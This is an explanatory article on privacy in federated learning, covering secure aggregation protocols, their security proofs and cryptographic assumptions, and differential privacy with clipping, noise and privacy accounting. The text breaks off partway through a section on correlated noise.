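# Secure aggregation, differential privacy and what a released federated model reveals about its training data

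## Federated learning and who can see what

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without any of them handing the data over. The parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends a central server only its update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions). The server combines the updates into one global model. Google researchers McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) describes large production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Google, for example, trains the next-word and emoji suggestions of its phone keyboard this way.

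Federated learning is appealing because messages and medical records stay where they are. But each update is computed from that data, and the finished model, which strangers may obtain, is built from thousands of these updates. How much of the original data someone can recover depends on who they are and what they receive.

### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues' federated averaging algorithm runs in rounds. At the start of round t, the server holds the current global model, a list of parameters wₜ. It picks a random group of clients, the cohort, and sends wₜ to each.

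Client k has nₖ training examples. It splits them into small batches and, for each batch b, takes one step of ordinary gradient descent:

w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b)

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are on that batch. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the client moves the other way, by an amount that the step size η sets. After a few passes over its data the client has its own version of the model, wₖ, and its update is the difference Δₖ = wₖ − wₜ. The server then averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data:

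wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) Δₖ

where n is the number of examples in the whole cohort. The new model goes out to the next cohort and the cycle starts again. (In the original description clients return wₖ itself. This makes no difference to privacy, because the server knows wₜ and can do the subtraction.)

As an illustration, suppose a model parameter starts at 0.500 and three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Training changes the parameter by +0.10 on the first phone, +0.02 on the second and −0.03 on the third. The average change, weighted by number of examples, is 0.010 + 0.006 − 0.018 = −0.002, so the new global value is 0.498. The first phone's large change helped determine this value but is barely visible in it.

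Clients take many steps per round because sending data is slow and computing on a modern phone is fast. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging less often cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with averaging after every step.

They also saw from the beginning that an update can reveal information about the user it came from. In their example, a simple text model looks only at which words occur. A word the user has never typed contributes nothing to the gradient, so the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user has entered. They considered the sum of many gradients from a larger, denser network harder to attack, but not safe. As they point out, an update can never contain more information than the data behind it, but that limit still allows it to reveal a lot.

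### Phones and institutions

Federated learning over millions of phones uses the same algorithm as federated learning among a few hospitals, but the two differ in most other ways. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, call these settings "cross-device" and "cross-silo". They report that a typical phone project draws on a population of a million to ten billion devices, uses 50 to 5,000 of them per round, and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A phone might join only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. About 5% or more of the phones in a round fail or drop out, and each phone will probably take part only once.

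An institutional project has perhaps 2 to 100 clients. Nearly all are always available, and each may take part in every round. Hospitals are the standard example. A briefing by the EU's data protection supervisor and Spain's data protection agency (European Union, 2025) cites work on brain tumours, where no single location had enough data to train a model.

Federated learning raises different privacy issues for phones than for hospitals. Averaging over 5,000 phones dilutes each phone's update far more than averaging over three hospitals dilutes each hospital's. A hospital that joins every round receives every version of the global model, while most phones see only one. A phone usually holds data about its owner, but a hospital holds data about thousands of patients who are not themselves clients. Hiding a hospital's contribution is therefore a different goal from hiding one patient's record,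 and a privacy claim needs to specify which is meant.

### The observers

The server has access to the most information, because under plain federated averaging it receives each client's update separately and has every version of the global model. "The server" here means anyone with full control of the machine, whether the company that runs it or an intruder. Avent and colleagues distinguish an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but analyzes everything it receives, from a malicious one, which may also tamper with the training.

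Each client receives the global model at the start of each round it joins, but does not receive other clients' updates. Under plain averaging, the difference between two consecutive global models is the cohort's average update, so a client that sees both models can compute it. If the cohort is two hospitals and each knows how much data the other has, each can recover the other's update exactly by removing its own contribution from the average.

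In their survey, Avent and colleagues treat the engineers who commissioned the model as a separate group. These engineers may see the results of several training runs with different settings. What the system releases to them is a design decision that is easy to overlook.

Once the model is trained, some users can only query it, which means submitting an input and getting back a prediction, perhaps with a confidence score. Others can download the model and so have every parameter. They can run it offline as often as they like and measure its loss on any record they choose. Neither group sees the training itself. With phone software, the distinction between the two groups is weak. The finished model may go out to hundreds of millions of devices, and anyone with full control of one device can read the parameters off it, so a keyboard company would be unwise to assume that its users can only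 query the model.

### What an observer might learn

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2025) has separate headings for membership inference, property inference and data reconstruction.

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record, or a given client, was in the training data. The attacker already has the record. Models often make the attack possible because they tend to be more confident, and to have a lower loss, on examples they trained on. Membership alone can reveal sensitive information. If hospitals train a model on their cancer patients, an insurer that holds someone's details and finds that they were in the training data learns that person's diagnosis.

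Property inference means learning a general trait of one client's data or of the whole training set, without necessarily recovering any individual record. Suppose several banks train a fraud detector together, and one of them works out from the updates that a competitor's customers suffer card fraud at twice the usual rate. That bank has learned something its competitor meant to keep private, even though no customer's transactions have leaked.

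Reconstruction means recovering some or all of the training data. For example, a language model might complete a user's sentence with someone else's social security number from its training data. Researchers have extracted such numbers from language models.

Official guidance differs on how often training data can be reconstructed from updates. CDEI's *Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a post from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, says reconstruction is "often possible". The European Union briefing says it "in most cases may not be possible" and is expected to recover only a fraction of the data where it works. The briefing adds that the difficulty depends on the set-up, which probably explains much of the difference. It still warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous, and calls for case-by-case assessment.

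### Input privacy and output privacy

The CDEI post is part of NIST's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Blog Series* (2023), ten posts that experts from the two governments published between December 2023 and January 2025. The series distinguishes attacks on the updates during training from attacks on the trained model. Techniques that stop the first kind provide input privacy, and techniques that stop the second provide output privacy.

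CDEI's wording is a little too generous to both. It has input privacy preventing an adversary from learning "anything" about the inputs, and output privacy preventing the adversary from learning anything about the training data. Neither can be literally true. A sum always tells you something about the numbers in it, and a model that reflected nothing of its training data would be useless. More exact definitions are these:

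- **Input privacy:** no party learns another's input to a computation beyond what the result itself reveals.
- **Output privacy:** the result reveals little about any one contributor's data.

The clause "beyond what the result itself reveals" matters because the result can reveal a participant's input even when the protocol works perfectly. In the example of the three phones, a flawless protocol would give the server only the total, −0.002, and input privacy would be complete. But if whoever runs the server also owned the second and third phones, they would know that those two contributed 0.006 and −0.018. They could then work out that the first contributed 0.010, which at a weight of one tenth is the original +0.10. The protocol would not have failed, because this inference uses only the total and the contributions they already knew.

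Conversely, a server could read every update in the clear, add enough random noise to the model, and release only the noisy version. The public would then learn little about any client, but the server's operator could still learn a great deal from the updates.

The standard tool for input privacy is secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol in which clients disguise their updates so that the server can recover their sum but no individual update. The standard tool for output privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the probability of any given result changes by no more than a stated amount when one person's or one client's data is added to or removed from the training set. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* argues that federated averaging alone provides no input privacy and that secure aggregation is an effective defence against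 attacks on individual updates. NIST's later post, *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, explains that a complete system also needs output privacy and names differential privacy as its strongest known form.

People mix the two up partly because federated learning looks private "at first glance", as CDEI puts it. The data never moves, which is easily mistaken for complete protection, and secure aggregation then seems to close the one remaining gap. Secure aggregation also gives the output some protection, because a sum over thousands of phones blurs each phone's contribution, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on how much remains visible.

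The structure of federated training also makes it easy to confuse input privacy with output privacy. Secure aggregation outputs the sum of the clients' updates, so input privacy doesn't limit what that sum reveals. To an engineer, though, the sum looks like an internal step toward the real output, the finished model. The server receives such a sum in every round, possibly thousands of times. In some systems, each client adds a little noise to its own update before secure aggregation, so the noise is added to the input even though its purpose is to protect the output.

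Avent and colleagues put the distinction in terms of *how* a result is computed and *what* is computed. Daly and colleagues make a similar split between data minimisation, which limits what each party can access along the way, and data anonymisation, which limits what a released result says about an individual. Set against the list of observers, the two tools divide up like this:

| Observer | Sees during training | Sees after training | Protection that applies |
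|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Every update and every global model | The final model | Secure aggregation for single updates; differential privacy for the sums, if the noise goes in before the server sees them |
| Other clients | The global model in rounds they join | The final model, if they receive it | Differential privacy |
| Engineers | Whatever models and statistics the system releases to them | The same, often from several runs | Differential privacy, covering everything released |
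| Users who can only query | Nothing | Predictions | Differential privacy |
| Anyone who downloads the model | Nothing | Every parameter | Differential privacy |

Secure aggregation helps only against the server, because the server is the only observer in the table that would otherwise receive individual updates. Differential privacy covers observers further down the table, but it doesn't always prevent property inference. It hides the presence of one unit, either a record or a client. If the unit is a whole bank, the guarantee also limits what anyone can learn about that bank's fraud rate, but if it is a single transaction, the model can still reveal that rate. In either case, a pattern that runs across all the banks will survive, because the banks trained the model to find such patterns.

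## What is proved about secure aggregation

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents a secure aggregation protocol for phones, which can't contact each other directly and often drop out halfway. It proves that, under certain conditions, the server learns nothing about honest clients' updates beyond their sum.

### Masks that cancel

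Suppose clients 1, 2 and 3 hold the updates 4, 7 and −2. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, called a mask, which the server doesn't know. The masks are 5 for clients 1 and 2, 11 for clients 1 and 3, and 3 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +5 +11 | 20 |
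| 2 | 7 | −5 +3 | 5 |
| 3 | −2 | −11 −3 | −16 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The server receives 20, 5 and −16. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the total is still 9.

A mask hides an update perfectly only if every possible value of the mask is equally likely, and no method can choose evenly among all whole numbers. The protocol therefore works modulo a fixed number R, so numbers wrap round at R as the hours do at 12. With R = 100, the server would receive 20, 5 and 84, and their total, 109, wraps round to 9. Real updates are long lists of fractions. An earlier paper, *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016), describes how to turn them into whole numbers below R by limiting their size, rescaling them and rounding.

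An update with a million entries needs a mask with a million entries for every pair of clients, which is far too much data for phones to exchange. In the 2017 protocol, each pair agrees on a short random seed instead. Both clients then expand the seed into a full-length mask with a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't have the seed.

The clients use Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on the seed through a server that mustn't learn it. One client picks a secret number x and publishes gˣ, where g is a fixed element of a suitable mathematical group. The other picks y and publishes gʸ. Each raises the other's public value to the power of its own secret, so both get gˣʸ, and they hash this to get the seed. The server passes on gˣ and gʸ but has no known feasible way to compute gˣʸ from them.

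### Dropouts and late arrivals

Suppose client 3 loses its connection after agreeing on the masks but before sending its masked value. The server holds 20 and 5, which add up to 25, but the correct sum for the two remaining clients is 11. The extra 14 comes from the masks 11 and 3, which client 3's masked value would have cancelled.

The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for those two masks. But in a large cohort, some of the clients it asks will also drop out, and it would then need another recovery round for them, and so on.

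Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this with Shamir's secret sharing. Before anyone sends a masked update, each client splits the secret key behind its pair masks into shares. It draws a random polynomial curve of degree t − 1 whose height at zero is the key, and gives every client one point on the curve as a share. Any t points determine the curve and so reveal the key, but t − 1 points fit every possible key equally well. If client 3 disappears, any t of the remaining clients can send the server their shares of its key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the masks 11 and 3, and subtracts them.

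This fix creates a new problem if client 3 was only slow. Its −16 may arrive after the server has learned both of its masks, and the server can then add 11 and 3 back to recover −2. A dishonest server wouldn't have to wait for a slow phone, because it could falsely tell the others that client 3 had dropped out.

Each client therefore adds a second mask of its own, made from a private seed that it also splits into shares. If client 3's private mask is 6, it sends −10 instead of −16. Removing the pair masks now gives the server 4, from which it can't recover the update without knowing the 6. The server asks the other clients for shares of a client's private seed if that client's update arrived, or for shares of its key if it didn't. An honest client never hands over both kinds of share for the same client.

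Written out, client u with update xᵤ sends

yᵤ = xᵤ + PRG(bᵤ) + Σᵥ ±PRG(sᵤᵥ)  (mod R)

where PRG is the pseudorandom generator, bᵤ is the private seed and sᵤᵥ is the seed that u shares with client v. The sign is plus if v has the higher number and minus if it has the lower one.

With 1,024 clients and updates of about a million 16-bit entries, secure aggregation requires each client to send and receive 1.73 times as much data as it would by sending its update in the clear. Most of the increase comes from using 26 bits per entry instead of 16, so that the sum doesn't overflow.

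The server has to do much more computing when clients drop out, because for each missing client it must regenerate one full-length mask per surviving client. In a test with 500 clients and 100,000 entries, it needed about 2 seconds of computing when nobody dropped out, 62 seconds when 10% did and 143 seconds when 30% did. *LightSecAgg* (2021), which proposes an alternative protocol, describes regenerating the masks as a major bottleneck for large cohorts.

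### The simulation theorem

Bonawitz and colleagues proved their protocol secure by simulation, the standard method in this branch of cryptography. A simulator is an efficient program that takes the sum of the updates as input, but no individual update, and makes up all the messages that the server would receive. Their theorem for an honest-but-curious server is that some simulator produces messages that no efficient test can tell from real ones with more than a negligible advantage.

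Suppose the server could extract client 3's update from the messages. The same method would work just as well on simulated messages, since otherwise it could be used to tell real messages from simulated ones. But the simulator made its messages from the sum alone. So the server could have worked out from the sum anything it can learn from the protocol.

In the three-client example, updates of 0, 0 and 9 with pair masks of 5, 15 and 10 also produce the messages 20, 5 and −16. With R = 100, any three updates that add up to 9 produce these messages under exactly 100 of the million possible sets of masks. The messages therefore give the server no reason to prefer one such set of updates over another, so a simulator can pick three random numbers that add up to 9.

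In the full protocol, the masks are generated from seeds and encrypted shares of secrets pass through the server, so the proof needs more steps. It starts with the real messages and, one at a time, replaces the Diffie–Hellman keys with random keys, the encrypted shares with encrypted zeros, and the generated masks with truly random ones. Anyone who could detect one of these replacements could break the corresponding cryptographic tool. After the last replacement, the messages depend on the individual updates only through their sum.

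In the theorem, the simulator also receives the list of clients that dropped out at each stage, so the protocol doesn't prevent the server from learning which clients took part. If fewer than t masked updates arrive, the simulator needs no sum, because the server then learns nothing about the updates.

### What the exact sum gives away

The theorem covers only what the messages reveal beyond the sum. It sets no limit on what the sum itself reveals, because the simulator is given the sum as input.

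As in the earlier example with three phones, participants who pool what they know can subtract their own contributions from the total. Clients 1 and 2 contributed 4 + 7 = 11, so once they learn the total is 9, they know client 3's update was −2.

The formal theorem openly allows for this. When some clients collude with the server, the simulator receives the colluders' own updates and the sum of everyone else's. If clients 1 and 2 are the colluders, "everyone else" is client 3, so the simulator receives −2 as an input. It can then produce perfectly convincing messages, and the theorem holds even though client 3 has no privacy left. (With three clients this requires t = 3, so nobody may drop out.)

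No protocol that always delivers the correct total can hide client 3's update from someone who sees the total and knows the other updates. If client 3's update had been 6 instead of −2, the total would have been 17 instead of 9, so that person could always tell the two cases apart.

For an outsider who doesn't know the other updates, they blur client 3's, but the theorem doesn't say by how much.

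To protect client 3 against someone who knows everything else, the system has to release something other than the exact sum. Rounding isn't enough, because a small change in one update could still show. If the server rounded totals to the nearest ten, for example, 14 would become 10 and 16 would become 20. Randomness removes these sharp boundaries, because either version of the update could then lead to the same announcement.

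### Who has to be honest

The first condition of the theorem for an honest-but-curious server is that fewer than t clients collude with the server, because t colluding clients could pool their shares and rebuild other clients' secrets. A high threshold t also guarantees that the sum covers many clients, but it makes the protocol fail if too many phones drop out.

The protocol needs tighter limits against a malicious server, which could tell half the clients that client 3 had dropped out and the other half that it hadn't, and so collect both kinds of share. Bonawitz and colleagues add a round of messages to prevent this. Each client signs the list of survivors that the server showed it, and hands over its shares only after seeing at least t signatures on that same list.

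The threshold t then has to satisfy 2t > n + c, where n is the number of clients and c the number that collude. To get two different lists accepted, the server would need t signatures on each, or 2t in total. Each honest client signs only once but a colluder can sign both lists, so the server can collect at most (n − c) + 2c = n + c signatures, which is fewer than 2t. With 1,000 clients and a threshold of 667, the server can collude with up to 333 clients and the sum will still contain the updates of at least 334 honest ones. The protocol also tolerates up to 333 dropouts.

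These numbers hold only if the clients are real. All messages between clients pass through the server, so a malicious server could invent 999 clients, give their public keys to one real phone and receive all of that phone's shares. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore assume a trustworthy directory in which each client registers its own public key, so that the others can check its signatures. Without such a directory, the server has to be honest at the start, when it passes on the public keys.

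A directory stops the server from impersonating registered clients. It helps less if the server can register unlimited fake clients, since these count as colluders. With enough of them, the server can subtract their known values from the total to learn what the real clients contributed. Someone other than the server therefore has to control registration.

The proof for malicious parties covers only privacy. A malicious client can still spoil the sum, for instance by sending double its real update. The server can't see individual updates, so it can't check their size. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues judged that even one cryptographic proof that a client's numbers were in the right range would take more resources than the whole protocol.

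### Later protocols

In the original protocol, every client exchanges keys and masks with every other, so each client's work grows with the size of the cohort. Sharing masks with only a few other clients, called neighbours, would reduce this work, but Bonawitz and colleagues saw two dangers in it. If the clients split into separate clusters, the masks cancel within each cluster and the server can learn each cluster's sum. A malicious server that knows which clients are neighbours can also pretend that carefully chosen clients have dropped out.

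*Secure Single-Server Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) presents protocols whose overhead per client grows only with a power of the logarithm of the cohort size, so going from a thousand clients to a million raises it far less than a thousandfold. Bell and colleagues prove privacy against an attacker who controls the server and up to a fixed fraction of the clients. In one version the server is honest-but-curious, and in the other it is "semi-malicious", which falls between honest-but-curious and fully malicious.

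The LERNA framework by Li, Lin and colleagues reduces the number of messages when the same clients take part in many sums. The clients share their secrets once and reuse that setup, which saves one round of communication per sum.

All the protocols based on pair masks make clients wait for each other, since a client can't compute its masks until it knows who its partners are. *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of phones checking in at ten per second. Gathering 10,000 of them takes over 15 minutes, and by then the first ones may have dropped out. In Willow, each client sends a single message whenever it is ready and can then disconnect.

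Willow does this with masks that don't have to cancel. In simplified form, each client picks its own key and adds it to its update. With keys of 30, 12 and 17, the updates 4, 7 and −2 become 34, 19 and 15, which add up to 68. Each client also encrypts its key so that only a separate committee, the decryptors, can open it. The encryption lets the server add up the keys without opening any of them. The decryptors open only the sum of the keys, 59, and the server subtracts it from 68 to get 9, the sum of the updates. In the real protocol, the keys are short and a special form of encryption expands them to the length of the updates, so the decryptors' work doesn't depend on that length. For updates with 100,000 entries, Bell-Clark and colleagues measured an upload of under 500 kilobytes and 407 milliseconds of server computation per client.

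Willow's proof assumes that a majority of the decryptors are honest, because they could decrypt a single client's key as easily as the sum. If the server may be malicious, a second group, the verifiers, must check that the server includes each client at most once, and a majority of them must be honest too. In return, only the decryptors and verifiers need a trusted directory of keys, while clients need only the decryptors' public key.

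The proof also allows an attacker to control every client but one, though the sum then gives away the last client's update.

### Cryptographic assumptions

Shamir's secret sharing is secure against any amount of computing power. The other components are secure only if certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved.

For an honest-but-curious server, Bonawitz and colleagues mainly assume that someone who sees gˣ and gʸ can't distinguish the hashed gˣʸ from random bits. They also assume that the pseudorandom generator and the encryption are secure. For a malicious server, they need a stronger version of the Diffie–Hellman assumption and secure signatures, and they treat a hash function as if it were a perfectly random function.

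Secure aggregation depends most on the Diffie–Hellman assumption, because the same kind of key agreement protects both the pair masks and the encrypted shares of the private seeds. A server that could break this key agreement could remove both masks from a client's message, even one it had stored years earlier. A training round therefore stays private only if the assumption holds for as long as the updates remain sensitive.

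On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet but named no algorithms, so any effect on secure aggregation is unknown. There were rumours about P-256, the elliptic curve on which Bonawitz and colleagues' prototype ran Diffie–Hellman. The day before the announcement, Martin (2026) reported in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* that Google's browser would stop trusting website certificates from authorities that sign with P-256. Martin also reported that the security technologist Bruce Schneier had heard from one source that P-256 was broken, though Schneier didn't know the details and warned that cryptographers call anything weaker than its design "broken". Nobody has confirmed the rumour, and Google may simply be following older government guidance. The protocol doesn't depend on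 P-256 and would work with any group in which the Diffie–Hellman assumption holds.

Willow relies on a different problem, Ring-LWE (ring learning with errors), which is roughly to recover a secret from equations that contain small random errors. Cryptographers favour this family of problems partly because they expect it to withstand quantum computers. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum attack on some versions of Ring-LWE and related problems. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the attack is hopelessly impractical against the current US post-quantum standards, and Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream systems of this type with ordinary computers.

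That is only partly reassuring for Willow. CIRG explains that the attack's advantage over older ones grows with the size of the ring, which the US standards keep small and fixed. Systems built on Ring-LWE usually rely on a larger ring for security, so the estimates for the standards don't necessarily apply to Willow.

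## What is proved about differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) adds random noise, so that subtracting the other clients' updates from the sum no longer reveals the remaining one. Engineers decide how much noise is enough by using a definition that *Our Data, Ourselves* (Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues, 2006) introduced as "δ-approximate ε-indistinguishability".

### The definition

Take two datasets, d and d′, that are identical except that one of them also contains the data of one extra client. Let M be a procedure that makes random choices, such as a training algorithm that adds noise. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair in either order and every set S of possible outputs,

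Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M(d) is the model produced by training on d. S can be any set of models, such as all those that complete "my number is" with a particular phone number. The data is fixed, so the probabilities come only from the randomness in M.

If δ is zero, ε limits the factor by which one client's data can raise the probability of any outcome. That factor is at most 1.105 (a 10.5% increase) at ε = 0.1, about 2.7 at ε = 1, and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

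Randomised response, a survey method from 1965, shows how this works. As Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024) describe it in *Differential Privacy*, each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the sensitive trait therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A "yes" never proves that a person has the trait, but the researcher can still estimate how many people do. If 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", about 300 of them probably have the trait, because 3/4 of 300 plus 1/4 of 700 is 400.

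The number δ allows for rare outcomes in which the ratio is larger. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, interprets δ as an upper bound on the probability of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset. It has to be far smaller than 1/n, where n is the number of people in the dataset. With δ = 1/n, a procedure could publish one randomly chosen person's record every time it ran and still meet the definition, even with ε = 0.

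The definition covers sets of outputs because checking single outputs isn't enough when δ is above zero. Vadhan's example is a procedure that publishes the entire dataset along with a random whole number from 1 to 1/δ. Each output has a probability of only δ, so the procedure would pass a check of single outputs, even though it exposes everyone's data on every run.

The differential privacy guarantee holds against an attacker who has unlimited computing power and already knows every other client's data. Unlike the proofs for secure aggregation, it doesn't rely on any mathematical problem being hard.

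### Clipping and Gaussian noise

Noise can hide a client only if there is a limit on how far that client can move the result. Updates to a neural network have no natural limit, so the training algorithm imposes one by clipping:

clip(Δ) = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖)

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and C is the limit. An update of (3, 4) has length 5. With C = 2, clipping multiplies both entries by 0.4 and gives (1.2, 1.6), which points in the same direction but has length 2. Updates shorter than 2 stay as they are. After clipping, adding or removing one client changes the sum of the updates by a length of at most C, and this maximum change is called the sensitivity of the sum.

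The next step is to add Gaussian noise, drawn separately for each parameter from a bell curve. Suppose C = 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ = 5. For one parameter, the sum is 100 without a certain client and 101 with it. A published value of 111 is 1.5 times as likely if the sum is 101 as if it is 100, and a published value of 126 is 2.8 times as likely.

This ratio keeps growing further out, so no value of ε covers every output. But the noise exceeds five standard deviations less than once in a million draws, and δ can allow for such cases. Dwork and colleagues calculated that for C = 1 and ε up to 1, a noise variance of 2 ln(2/δ)/ε² is enough. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this gives a standard deviation σ of about 5.4. Halving ε or doubling C doubles σ. The same σ works for a whole list of parameters, because Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions, so only the length of the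 client's change matters.

This formula doesn't include the number of clients, so a sum over ten hospitals needs as much noise as a sum over 5,000 phones. Dividing each sum by its number of clients gives an average with noise of 0.54 for the hospitals and about 0.001 for the phones. The noise needed for client-level privacy is therefore much easier to tolerate with a large cohort.

### Federated averaging with noise

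McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, applied clipping and noise to federated averaging. With K clients that all have equal weight, one round of their algorithm works like this:

1. The server includes each client in the cohort independently with probability q, so the size of the cohort varies around qK.
2. Each selected client trains on its own data and clips its update to length C.
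3. The server adds up the clipped updates and divides by qK, the expected size of the cohort.
4. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = zC/(qK) to every parameter of this average, and then adds the noisy average to the global model.

In symbols,

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + (1/qK) Σₖ clip(Δₖ) + noise

The noise multiplier z is the ratio of the noise to the most that one client can contribute. The server adds the noise here, though clients can also add it.

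Dividing by the expected size of the cohort simplifies the proof. If the server divided by the actual size, an extra client would change both the sum and the denominator. With a fixed denominator, the extra client changes only the sum, so the average moves by at most C/(qK). When clients have different amounts of data, the algorithm also caps each client's weight so that someone with a million messages can't dominate the average.

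McMahan and colleagues tested the algorithm on posts by 763,430 Reddit users. With an average of 100 users per round and a clipping limit of C = 20, a noise multiplier of 1 means noise of 0.2 per parameter, which destroyed the model's accuracy. With 5,000 users and C = 15, the noise fell to 0.003, which did little damage to accuracy. Training for about 5,000 rounds at that setting gives ε = 4.6 with δ = 10⁻⁹. A low C distorts many updates and a high C requires more noise, so the researchers chose C by experiment.

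Choosing clients at random for each round also strengthens the guarantee, because a client's influence is harder to detect if the observer doesn't know whether it took part. Researchers call this amplification by sampling. The following values of ε, which McMahan and colleagues calculated for z = 1 and a δ somewhat below one divided by the number of clients, show how strong the effect is.

| Clients | Average cohort | ε after 1 round | ε after 1,000 rounds | ε after 1,000,000 rounds |
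|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 8.13 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 1.73 | 3.06 | 187 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

This benefit can disappear if an observer knows which clients took part. In *Projection-Based Federated Learning on Compact Submanifolds with Geometry-Independent Differential Privacy* (2026), the server records which clients take part in each round, so the guarantee must cover a client selected in every round.

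### Releasing the model

Anything computed from a differentially private output, without going back to the data, is differentially private with the same ε and δ. Vadhan proves this property, called post-processing, in a few lines. Suppose someone runs a program F on the trained model. The result falls in a set T exactly when the model belongs to the set of models that F maps into T. The definition of differential privacy covers every set of models, including this one, so the same limit applies to F's result. If F makes random choices, the limit holds for each way they could turn out, and therefore on average.

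The operator can therefore send the model to every participant and publish it. Others can compress it, combine it with other data or query it any number of times, and the guarantee for the training clients stays the same. The proof also covers attacks not yet invented, because an attack is a program that takes the model as input.

In noisy federated averaging, the differential privacy guarantee covers the whole sequence of global models. A client can save and compare every version without weakening the guarantee, because the calculation of ε assumes that the observer has them all and the comparison is only post-processing. But the guarantee does not protect against someone who saw the updates before noise was added.

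Every use of the private data needs its own protection. McMahan and colleagues took their model's 10,000-word dictionary from other text, because choosing frequent words from the users' own posts would have required a separate private method. If engineers fine-tune the finished model on the same clients' data without adding noise, the guarantee no longer covers the result.

### Adding up over rounds

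Each training round uses the private data again, so the privacy losses accumulate. Dwork and colleagues proved that T uses of an (ε, δ)-differentially private procedure are together (Tε, Tδ)-differentially private, even if each use depends on earlier results. Federated learning needs the guarantee to hold in that case because clients compute their updates from the model that earlier rounds produced. *DP-FedSOFIM* (2026), which proposes a different way to update the global model, relies on this composition result and on post-processing for its own privacy guarantee.

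Simple addition is usually far too pessimistic because it assumes that every round gives the attacker the strongest possible evidence, always in the same direction. In the example with σ = 5, a published value of 111 is evidence that the client took part, but a value of 90 is equally strong evidence that it didn't. Over many rounds, much of this evidence cancels out.

The standard measure of the evidence is the privacy loss, which for an output y is

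L(y) = ln( Pr[M(d) = y] / Pr[M(d′) = y] )

The privacy loss is 0.42 for the value 111 and −0.42 for 90. For continuous outputs, the loss is calculated from probability densities instead of probabilities. With Gaussian noise, the loss follows a bell curve with some mean ρ and variance 2ρ.

In *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, Bun and Steinke (2016) turned this observation into a definition, zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). A procedure satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every number α above 1, the average of e^((α−1)L) is at most e^((α−1)αρ). Large losses must then be about as rare as under Gaussian noise, or rarer.

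For Gaussian noise on a clipped sum, ρ = C²/(2σ²), or 1/(2z²). The ρ of several rounds simply adds up, and at the end a formula converts the total into the usual terms for any chosen δ:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

With z = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a client that takes part in one round has ρ = 0.02 and ε = 1.07. After four rounds, ρ is 0.08 and ε has about doubled to 2.18. After 100 rounds, ρ is 2 and ε is 12.5, whereas adding up the ε of each round would give 107. These figures assume no amplification by sampling. McMahan and colleagues used a related method, the moments accountant, which takes that amplification into account.

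ρ also adds up across training runs. If engineers train ten models on the same clients with the same noise and see all ten, ρ is ten times as high as for a single model.

### Correlated noise

Amplification by sampling requires random cohorts. A company training on phones can't easily choose them at random, because it has to use whichever phones are charging and connected. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2021) therefore introduced DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader), which adds noise in a way that doesn't depend on random selection.

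The current global model is the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far. If the server adds independent noise in each round, the sum after 1,000 rounds contains 1,000 draws of noise. DP-FTRL instead arranges the rounds in a binary tree. Each round has its own node, as does each successive block of two rounds, four, eight and so on. Each node holds the sum of the updates from its rounds plus a single draw of noise.

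For the total after round 7, the server adds the nodes for rounds 1–4, rounds 5–6 and round 7, so the total contains three draws of noise. After round 8, it needs only the node for rounds 1–8, which contains one draw. The new noise therefore cancels part of the old noise from one round to the next.

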